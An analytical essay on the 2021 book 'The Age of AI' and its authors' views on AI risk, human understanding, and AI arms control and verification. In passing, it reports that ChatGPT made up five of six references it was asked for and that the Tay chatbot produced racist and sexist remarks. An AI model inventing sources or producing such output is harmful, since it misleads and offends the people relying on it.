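# Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's "The Age of AI" (2021) and its view of AI risk

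## How the book came about, and what Schmidt had said before it

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021) is a book on artificial intelligence (AI) by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computing dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It went on sale on 2 November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public. The authors argue that AI will change how people acquire knowledge, how states keep the peace and how human beings see themselves. They also hold that people can steer its advance but not stop it. The tone was graver than the public was used to from Schmidt, who had repeatedly told audiences between 2014 and 2017 that fears about AI were overdone.

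Kissinger came to AI late and, by his own account, knew nothing about it. He had taught history and government at Harvard, helped develop the doctrines that governed nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He died in November 2023, aged 100. Schmidt ran Google through the 2000s and then chaired it and its parent company, Alphabet. By the time the book appeared, he had also led the National Security Commission on AI, a congressional body. Huttenlocher had been dean of Cornell Tech before he became the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing.

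The AI they write about is mostly machine learning, in which software learns by finding patterns in data or by trial and error, instead of following rules written by hand. For example, a bank that wants to catch card fraud can give a program millions of past payments, labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and let it adjust its internal numbers until it sorts new payments well. The programmers never write down what fraud looks like, and they may not be able to work it out from those numbers afterwards. Learning by trial and error helped produce AlphaGo, the Google program that beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in March 2016.

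Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work a person can. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, in December 2021, Schmidt stressed that an AGI would begin to set its own objectives, whereas people told the AI of the time what to do, however complicated the calculation. His example was a computer that is told only to work on physics and decides for itself to study dark matter. He expected such machines in "fifteen years or so", but added that others disagreed.

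### The lecture and the seminars

Kissinger objected to Google before he became interested in AI. He visited the company in 2008, worried that it threatened civilization, and met Schmidt there, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021). In an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, he said he had been alarmed that a single private company could supply the public with information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible. Google's engineers showed him that thought and analysis went into choosing what people saw, but he still did not want one company to have that power.

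The talk on AI came several years later, at a conference on transatlantic issues. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had been trying to avoid it. Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in because the lecture would raise fundamental issues. The speaker described a program that had learned Go by playing countless games against itself and correcting its mistakes. Kissinger's account in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, does not mention Schmidt. In that version, Kissinger was about to skip the session but stayed because of the opening of the presentation.

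The year of the lecture is less certain than most accounts suggest, but June 2015 is more likely than 2016. TIME places it at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference of European and North American leaders, and Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, repeats that date in Fortune. But Kissinger wrote in 2018 that the talk had taken place three years before, and that AlphaGo's victories followed in the months after it. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, before that year's meeting opened in June. The topics that Bilderberg Meetings (2016) announced for that year include "technological innovation" but not AI, while DW reported AI among the organizers' topics for 2015. Schmidt sat on the conference's steering committee in 2015, and an executive from Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, was due to attend, according to a Guardian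 report quoted in Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting*.

Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks and joined them himself. Kissinger recalled in TIME that he and Schmidt invited Huttenlocher at the end of that period, because of his technical competence, to see how they might write the discussions down. The three then met every Sunday afternoon for a year. Huttenlocher may have joined earlier, since all three wrote in The Atlantic in 2019 that they had been meeting for three years. That joint essay, *The Metamorphosis*, is a forerunner of the book and already makes its claim of inevitability: "This revolution is unstoppable." Each author said he could not analyse the matter from within his own field, and their stated aim was to frame a better set of questions together.

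### Kissinger's three worries

Much of the book's agenda goes back to what Kissinger wrote alone in 2018. He contrasted AI with the printing press, which in his telling spread the philosophical insights of the Enlightenment and let reason replace religious doctrine as the main way of explaining the world. He thought AI had reversed this order, with the technology arriving before a philosophy to guide it. He expected extraordinary benefits in medicine and clean energy, but also listed three areas of special concern.

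Kissinger first feared that AI may achieve unintended results. He thought it more likely that AI would misread its instructions because it lacked context than that it would turn on its makers, as in science fiction. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, which soon made racist and sexist remarks. Some technologists dismissed Tay as a badly run experiment. Kissinger replied that the problem was more fundamental, since people disagree about what counts as offensive, and he asked whether small deviations like Tay's could build up over time into catastrophic ones.

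His second worry was that AI may change how people reason and what they value, even when it does what they want. He wrote that Go players had sought to learn from the game as well as to win, while the program's only purpose was to win. If people copy the way the program plays, or merely accept its results, they may lose the habit of thinking that made the game worthwhile to them. He had a similar worry about children, who might pick up their values from talking with "untethered algorithms".

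Kissinger's last concern was that AI may reach the goal people set for it but be unable to give a rationale they can follow. He argued that every civilization has had a way to explain the world to itself, whether religion, reason, history or ideology, and asked what would become of human consciousness if machines surpassed its power to explain. He proposed that the US government consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision.

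Kissinger was wrong to claim in the essay that automation deals with means, whereas AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo's makers gave it the objective of winning, as Kissinger's own remark about its single purpose implies, and it found for itself only a way to win. Schmidt drew a better distinction in 2021, between systems that pursue aims people give them and a future AGI that would choose its own. The essay's three worries still apply, because a machine with a fixed, human-given aim can misread it, change the people who rely on the machine, or achieve the aim in a way that nobody understands.

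*The Age of AI* spreads these worries over seven chapters. It opens with an overview and a history of how people have explained the world, then covers the development of AI itself, the big online platforms, war and diplomacy, what AI does to people's sense of themselves, and what may come next.

### Schmidt's case for optimism, 2014 to 2017

Schmidt's best-known early remark on AI fears was about jobs, though headlines presented it more broadly. At a Financial Times event in New York in 2014, he called such concerns normal and "to some degree misguided", as Donnelly reported in *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns*. He pointed to the mechanical loom, which caused "absolute dislocation" but in his view left everyone better off, and to evidence that wages rise where computers arrive. Donnelly set this beside a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had written the week before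 that AI's long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all, a question the loom example doesn't address.

When Schmidt did address the larger fear, he mostly described what AI was for. In an article for the BBC, he presented it as software that sifts large amounts of data for things a person would want, such as music or a holiday. Martindale, in *Google's Eric Schmidt is optimistic that advanced AI won't kill us all*, noted that such personalization had earned Google billions in advertising and could also enclose people in bubbles of their own preferences. Kissinger had objected to something similar in 2008.

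In March 2016, within weeks of AlphaGo's victory, Schmidt argued at Columbia University that computers running amok were the stuff of movies (Roberts 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). He said automation would reach only low-skill, repetitive work, including some routine sports and earnings reporting, and that creative and caring jobs were "robust against everything". In war, he thought AI might protect the world's networks by spotting and isolating abnormal activity, and so "may be very pro-defense", though he added that nobody knew yet. He acknowledged that Google's leaders worried about AI in the hands of dictators. His most substantial reason for calm was that AI could solve problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them, and AlphaGo had taken teams of people two years to program.

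Schmidt and Thrun (2016) stated the position most fully in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, published in Fortune on 28 June 2016. Sebastian Thrun had worked on self-driving cars and by then led Udacity, an online education company. Schmidt and Thrun begin with ordinary uses of AI, such as fraud detection, translation, web search and the diagnosis of some cancers. They then argue from a comparison between human drivers and self-driving cars. Human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes and rarely from other people's, so the same errors recur and hundreds of thousands of people die on the roads every year. When one self-driving car makes an error, all of them learn from it, and each new car starts with everything its predecessors have learned.

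This is the strongest part of the article because it explains how AI could become safer the more people use it. This works only if somebody notices the error, the error is small enough to survive, and there is time to correct it before it happens again on a large scale. Car crashes mostly meet these conditions, but a failure in a weapons system might meet none of them. Shared learning can also spread faults, since a faulty update reaches every car as fast as a correction does. Kissinger later made a related point, warning in 2018 that AI would make mistakes faster than people do, and bigger ones.

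Schmidt and Thrun then argue from history. People once thought that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous to use. Those fears subsided, they write, once the technologies were in the hands of millions and people were developing them "openly and collaboratively". AI could free people from menial and repetitive work, as farming machinery freed them from picking crops by hand. It could also improve what they do by choice: Lee, they report, played much better after his match with AlphaGo. But the two precedents differ. The camera's critics worried about taste, whereas electricity does kill people and became tolerable through insulation, fuses and wiring codes as well as familiarity. Both technologies also turned out well, and someone who had spent his career on nuclear weapons would have chosen a different precedent.

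The article relies most on openness as a safeguard. Google had released TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit, as free software whose code anyone could read and improve, and Schmidt and Thrun expected this to let the best minds everywhere "control and improve AI". They wanted a diverse range of people in many countries to build AI. Open code helps outsiders find faults, but it is equally available to the dictators Schmidt had mentioned at Columbia three months earlier, and the article offers no way to keep it from them.

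Schmidt and Thrun were less dismissive of doomsday scenarios than their title suggests. They called such scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration" and said that Google and other companies were doing rigorous research on AI safety, including how to make sure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to and how to protect such systems against cyberattack. They were calm because the AI of the day did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks for which it had many examples, and because no researcher wanted a Hollywood dystopia. The second reason is weak, since a disaster could happen by accident. They concluded that the "hypothetical, long-term concerns are far outweighed by our excitement for the endless possibilities". Whichever date for the Bilderberg lecture is correct, Schmidt had by then already sent Kissinger back into the room to hear about AI's fundamental issues. He seems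 to have thought the deep questions were real and worth a statesman's time, but too remote for the public to need to worry about.

In February 2017, Schmidt told the RSA security conference in San Francisco that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. As Hackett (2017) reported in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, he was talking about whether the technology would work. He had doubted that machine learning would scale up or generalize from specialized tasks to something more like the flexibility of a human mind. He changed his mind after a 2012 Google experiment in which a network running on thousands of processors learned to pick out cats in images from YouTube videos. He had become more confident in AI's power, but no more worried about it. He estimated that general AI was still decades away, and called questions about a robot uprising important philosophical ones "that we're not facing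 right now".

Much of his reassurance therefore rested on timing, and anyone who holds that view should worry more as the estimate shortens. In 2017 Schmidt showed no sign of expecting it to shorten soon. He told the conference that road safety and medical diagnosis would improve, and that he would stake his reputation on that being "the real narrative over the next five years". That period ended in February 2022, three months after *The Age of AI* came out.

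## Whether AI outruns human understanding

In the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that people have relied on their own reason to investigate and explain the world since the Enlightenment, about three hundred years ago, but that AI now reaches correct results in ways nobody can follow. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (2021), a short version of the case for The Wall Street Journal, they wrote that AI is coming to perceive aspects of the world faster than people do, differently, and sometimes "in ways we don't understand". People would then have correct results from machines, but nobody could explain why they were correct.

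The argument holds even when AI is right. That case is the most troubling, because people then have good reason to use the result and little reason to wait for an explanation. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt extended his example of a computer that studies dark matter by supposing that it solves the problem and nobody can work out how. People would have the solution, but they would no longer be "the top thinkers".

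### AlphaZero, halicin and GPT-3

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher base much of this argument on three systems. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network took in a position, assigned a probability to each move and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used those numbers to explore promising continuations and pick a move. The program played itself repeatedly, and the results were used to adjust the network, so each round of games was between slightly stronger players. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said it shook chess "to its roots". Kissinger told the Council audience that AlphaZero's strategies appeared nowhere in the records of human play, and the three authors inferred that it had conceived of the game in a new way.

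Researchers at MIT and elsewhere used a neural network to find the antibiotic halicin. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, tested 2,335 compounds to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained the network to predict this result from a molecule's structure, then used it to score molecules it had not been trained on. Kissinger inferred that the scientists know the drug works but "do not know why".

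GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of internet text, and it writes by adding one predicted word after another. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that its prose met the standard of the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if people could not tell its conversation from a person's.

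Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher concluded that AI can uncover "previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality". That is a large inference, because their examples need to show that AI can perceive things people cannot, rather than just find things people have missed.

### Two readings of Kant

The book uses Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* to make that step plausible. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, discusses this in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021). Kant argued that people know the world only as their senses and concepts present it, not as it is in itself. If those limits belong to the human mind, a different kind of mind might have different ones. Kant's insight could therefore prepare people for machines that know a reality beyond human perception.

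None of the three systems went beyond the limits Kant set on human knowledge, however. AlphaZero worked on a board of 64 squares, the antibiotic model on molecules represented as atoms and bonds, and GPT-3 on human writing. The patterns they found may be new and valuable, but they are patterns in human descriptions of the world as it appears to people, which is the world Kant thought people could know.

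Rotenberg answers with another work by Kant, the essay "What is Enlightenment?", whose motto is "Have the courage to use your own understanding". In it Kant worried about guardians who impose their judgement on others, and Rotenberg doubts that he would have welcomed opaque and unaccountable machines. Kant's two works are compatible, since people can accept that knowledge has limits and still refuse to let others think for them. But by choosing this essay, Rotenberg shifts the question from what people can know to whose judgement they must accept. He objects that the book would have people accept an AI's unexplained decision to refuse them credit or a job interview, and he asks whether the Age of AI would be a step back to an Age of Faith.

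His paraphrase fits Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's essays badly. In 2021 they recommended a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. Still, he quotes the book's prediction that "humans will remain unaware of what it is learning", and people who accept that prediction will find it hard to challenge a machine's decision.

*The Age of AI* also draws two of its three main examples, chess and antibiotics, from fields where an unexplained result is easiest to check, which makes them poor guides to credit and jobs. Anyone can see that AlphaZero won, and a laboratory can count dead bacteria, so people can trust those results before they can explain them. When a program rejects a loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A wrong rejection therefore goes undetected, and a stated reason may be the only thing the applicant can contest.

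### What "nobody understands it" can mean

In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, the three restated the argument in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that Enlightenment science advanced in steps, "with each step testable and teachable", so knowledge and understanding grew together. AI, they argued, starts with the answer instead, and "Inherently, highly complex AI furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They considered this contrary to almost everything since the Enlightenment.

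Medicine is a large exception, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. The essay also suggests that observations by machines might alter reality if, as the authors say quantum theory holds, observation creates it. But a language model doesn't measure particles when it processes text, and physicists' instruments were measuring them long before AI.

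The serious part of the essay conflates three claims: that the machine cannot explain itself, that nobody has explained its result yet, and that nobody ever could. The essay leaves open whether anyone will discover how language models work, but its word "inherently" suggests that nobody will. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, a sympathetic commentary from Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, reads it as making the third claim, in which knowledge again becomes "humanly unknowable" and belongs this time to an inhuman intelligence instead of to God. How a program reached an answer is also a separate question from why the answer is right, and people can settle one without the other.

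AlphaZero produced only moves and the antibiotic model only a score, so neither could explain its results. Schmidt compared such systems to a teenager who can't say why he did something, which seems to concede that people have the same trouble. ChatGPT gives reasons when asked, but they may be false. When Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, five were made up and the sixth had a real title but the wrong date.

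Mathematics is different because a proof is a kind of explanation. It sets out the steps to its conclusion, and a reader or a proof-checking program can test each one. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) write in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that, by September 2026, language models could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. The claim that AI gives answers without reasons was fair of AlphaZero, but it no longer holds for AI in general.

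### How halicin kills bacteria

Kissinger was wrong about halicin. Almost two years before he spoke, Stokes and colleagues had published experiments on why it works.

Their network scored a library of 6,111 molecules that scientists had investigated as treatments for human diseases. The researchers tested the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were new to the network, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules. From the 51 they picked a compound once studied as a diabetes treatment, because it was still at an early stage of development, looked unlike existing antibiotics and had low predicted toxicity. The network had ranked it only 89th, so the choice depended a good deal on human judgement.

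The network's predictions were not based on how a molecule kills bacteria, so the researchers had to work that out themselves. They first tried to breed resistant bacteria, whose mutations might have pointed to the drug's target, but no resistant bacteria had appeared after 30 days. They then measured how gene activity changed in treated cells. Genes for movement quickly became less active, a change that earlier work had linked to problems at the cell membrane.

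Bacteria draw energy from a difference in protons across that membrane. This difference has two parts, one in acidity and one in electric charge. Halicin was weaker in more alkaline surroundings. A fluorescent dye that tracks the electrical part responded as expected if the cells were compensating for a lost difference in acidity. Halicin also interfered with tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the acidity difference to enter cells, and strengthened kanamycin, which relies mainly on the electrical one. The researchers concluded that halicin collapses the difference in acidity, and suggested that it may do so after binding to iron.

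Researchers worked out how halicin acts through ordinary laboratory experiments, which they reported in the same paper as the drug's discovery. They did not need to know why the network had given halicin a high score, and the reason remained unclear.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also exaggerated the scale of the search. The 2021 essay describes AI modelling millions of compounds in days, and Schmidt spoke of 100 million. The research team did screen 107 million molecules in four days, but only after finding halicin. They tested 23 of those molecules, and eight worked. Conventional laboratory screens can handle hundreds of thousands of molecules, so one could have covered the library that contained halicin. The essay's claim that the drug could not have been found without AI is therefore wrong, although AI made the search much cheaper.

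### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The claim that nobody could ever understand AI is harder to test, because failing to explain something now is weak evidence that no one ever will. AlphaZero is a good test case because it plays chess better than any person and learned without human games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network.

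In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected and searched its internal numbers for patterns that distinguished them. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

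Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried puzzles built on these concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. With AlphaZero's move counted as the right answer, their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

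In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which it will soon have to retreat. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it retreats to. The detour provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which gives a fuller account, reports that the grandmaster called the idea "clever" after going through it. The move was surprising, but a strong player could follow the reasons for it.

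The study had only four players and no comparison group that took both rounds without the lesson. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for odder moves. But players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned. The larger limitation is that the researchers kept only teachable concepts, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, and some of it may be beyond them. Still, it is good evidence against the idea that people cannot, in principle, learn such knowledge. By the standard "The Age of AI" sets for Enlightenment science, halicin was testable and at least some of AlphaZero's chess could be taught.

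The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete, which favours the view in "The Age of AI". The grandmasters seem to have learned to use ideas that nobody could fully state, though good chess players have always done this to some extent.

### Henwood's objection and the Turing test

Doug Henwood doubted that the examples showed much. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (The Nation, 2021), he argued that a machine's skill at chess or Go may reveal more about those games than about AI, because their scope is so limited, and that even driving a car is harder. He added that editors had assembled GPT-3's best-known article, published in the Guardian, from the best parts of eight attempts.

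He was right that AlphaZero was narrow, since the games it played had fixed rules and an unambiguous way to tell who had won, but he was wrong to expect that AI's major benefits would keep failing to arrive. The medallists' statement describes progress on hard problems across mathematics by models of the same general kind as GPT-3, which he dismissed.

The evidence supports Henwood on GPT-3 itself. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, passed for human in 20% of games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which passed in 22%. Seven months later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported that GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual people.

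*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results for the stricter version of the test, in which a judge chats with a person and a program at the same time and must pick the person. Across 1,023 games of up to five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions were to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that persona, the figure was 36%. *The Age of AI* was therefore several years early, but machines did reach the standard.

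Passing the Turing test is little evidence that AI grasps a reality that people cannot. The judges mostly made small talk and relied on style and the flow of conversation, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know. A program has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, so the test rewards resembling people rather than surpassing them.

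### Who does the final thinking

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that his deepest concern was what AI would do to human thought. He said many great discoveries came from people who struggled with a problem for years and considered improbable alternatives. If AI makes answers easy to get, people may leave the "conceptual final thinking" to it and lose the qualities that produced quantum mechanics. The 2023 essay adds that critical thinking and writing may weaken from disuse, and that fluent answers will encourage people to trust machines too much. People could therefore stop understanding things well within their reach, even if AI itself remains within human understanding.

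Mathematicians have begun to report something like AI outrunning human understanding. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the medallists published a statement on 11 September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because anyone who solved a famous problem usually had to invent new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without anyone going through that process. The medallists warn that a large number of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

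People also learn by grappling with problems they fail to solve, and Kissinger wanted to protect that kind of grappling. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls that at about age 11 he seriously tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he discovered for himself a rule about the differences between successive powers.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because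 somebody understood each part of a long human proof well enough to write it, while nobody may understand an AI's proof until someone volunteers to study it. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), would protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but would not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

These are judgements about a few months of upheaval, and nobody in the dispute has measured a loss of understanding. But the disagreement is almost entirely about whether people will put in the work, rather than whether they can, so Kissinger's fear holds up better than the theory of hidden realities that came with it. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but he finds it naive to complain that companies have other goals and instead criticises the profession's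 own institutions. He writes that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what universities reward.

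## Security, world order and AI arms control

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry about human understanding in war as well as in science. A government in a crisis has to judge what its rival can do, and they argue that AI makes this much harder than nuclear weapons did.

The book's case depends on a comparison with earlier technologies, which Joshua Huminski summarized in his review for Diplomatic Courier. AI is easy to develop and deploy, dual-use (civilian and military), and potentially highly destructive. The book argues that no earlier technology had all three properties. Railways carried soldiers as well as goods, and many countries built them, but a railway destroys nothing by itself. Nuclear technology can power a city or destroy one, but few states can enrich uranium and build a warhead.

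| Technology | Dual use | Spreads easily | Great destructive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI, according to the book | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Biology complicates this scheme. The same laboratory skills can produce vaccines and weapons, many countries have those skills, and a contagious pathogen could kill millions. AI may therefore not be the first technology to combine these traits, but the precedent is not reassuring. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

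### Why missiles were easier to limit

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear technology was more transparent than AI because it "was large and could be counted". In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, write that the two superpowers found shared interests even while each was trying to get ahead. They informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and in the 1970s they negotiated limits on missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. Restraint developed where each side could check on the other, but the important advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly see where anyone has deployed it.

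In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Noema Magazine editor Nathan Gardels explains another difficulty from the book. An attacker can use ordinary civilian networks to launch a cyberattack from an address that nobody can trace. Even a government with good intelligence might not know what its findings meant. Once each superpower could destroy the other, a few hundred extra warheads changed little. But nobody knows whether a six-month lead in AI would be decisive or trivial, so each side has a reason to seek any advantage.

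The book, as Gizmodo quotes it, also warns that states using an AI-designed or AI-operated weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". That would be a new problem for deterrence, which requires each side to know roughly what it could do itself and what the other would do.

### How a mistake could become a war

Secrecy encourages governments to assume the worst about a rival, and speed leaves them less time to find out that they are wrong. For example, a country's defensive software might mistake a fault in its command network for the start of an attack and begin disabling the rival's systems. The rival's software would detect a real attack and respond, and both militaries could be on high alert before anyone had found the original fault. In a television interview reported by Fortune (2023), Kissinger said that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations".

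Schmidt told the Council that the most important danger was "launch on warning" systems, which he described as automatic weapons that might let a computer start a war by mistake. He conflated automatic weapons with launch on warning, a Cold War option of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. People make that decision, though they may have only minutes. Even if no government ever lets a computer launch a weapon, AI could make launch on warning more dangerous by giving those people a confident but false assessment.

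Huminski recalls the best-known near miss, in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was malfunctioning. Petrov is the standard example of why a person should stay in the loop, but his presence helped only because he had grounds for doubting the computer and some time to think. An officer who receives an unexplained conclusion from a system that is usually right may have neither.

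### What the book proposes

Gardels quotes or summarizes the book's main proposals:

- Leaders of rival states should talk to each other regularly, starting before any crisis.
- The leading AI and cyber powers should compare their military doctrines, so that each understands the other's motives and red lines.
- Nuclear states should review their fail-safe systems and protect command and early-warning networks against cyberattack.
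- Adversaries should agree on ways to lengthen the time for decisions in a crisis.
- People should keep final responsibility for using advanced weapons, even where defences have to be automatic.
- The major AI powers should stop others from acquiring AI for "unacceptably destructive purposes", through diplomacy and "the threat of force".

These proposals require different amounts of trust. A state that protects its own early-warning network is safer even if its rival does not, and this is largely true of keeping people in charge of nuclear launches too. Lengthening decision time is harder, because a state that waits while its rival automates could lose forces it needs to respond. Even talking carries a risk, since, as Kissinger pointed out at the Council, warning an adversary about a danger may teach him something he has not yet developed.

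The last proposal is the weakest because, if AI is easy to spread and hard to detect, a government that threatens force will often not know whom to threaten. Weapons programmes are much easier to find than computer files, yet the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

### Restraint and the race to be first

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted the great powers to compete "within a framework of verifiable limits", but they rejected a halt by the United States and its allies. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, they argued that the outcome "would not be a more peaceful world" but a less balanced one, with less democratic accountability over the most formidable weapons. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but not against a limit that both sides accept and can check, which they say they want. Their own account of software,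 however, suggests that checking will be very hard.

Schmidt went further in December 2021, saying that a country would want to reach AGI before its rivals could use it against it, and that "our country gets there first" should be the aim. Minutes earlier, Kissinger had said that no country would accept another's monopoly on a major technology. If Kissinger was right, China would feel bound to prevent an American attempt to reach AGI first.

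The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, had taken a similar position in March 2021. Its 756-page final report found that the United States was still slightly ahead of China but that China was catching up quickly. According to WVXU, an Ohio public radio station, the commission found the government unprepared for AI threats and told it to become "AI ready" by 2025. The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it doubted that anyone could verify one and expected Russia and China not to comply. But it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

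Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, who study the social effects of technology, think this kind of urgency feeds an arms race. In The American Prospect (2021), they note that the commission asked for $40 billion in federal investment and warned that China might eclipse the United States. They add that Schmidt modelled a new policy group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, on a 1950s Rockefeller project, led by Kissinger, that called for a vast increase in military spending.

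That precedent supports their argument better than they show. Many Americans in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful and that the United States was well ahead. Fear had driven an expansion that the facts did not justify, and the mistake was corrected only when the missiles could be counted. A false alarm about Chinese AI might last longer, because algorithms do not show up in satellite photographs.

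Whittaker and Suchman say less about what the United States should do if China does not slow down. They recommend "international solidarity and equitable resource distribution", which is a worthy aim but would not help the US government find out what Chinese laboratories are doing.

### Counting chips instead of missiles

The claim that AI spreads easily holds for finished models, which are sets of files that are easy to copy and that some developers publish for anyone to download. But training one of the most capable models is hard because it takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing power to do it. This is hard to reconcile with the book's three properties, and it makes an agreement look more feasible, since two countries can negotiate more easily than fifty.

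Schmidt's later work relies on the same bottleneck. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper compares AI chips to uranium, which governments controlled to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposes that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips and use features built into the chips to report their location. The immediate purpose is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but an inventory would also help two large powers check on each other.

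In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for whistleblowers. Using several methods together would make cheating harder, because a state would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of this technology.

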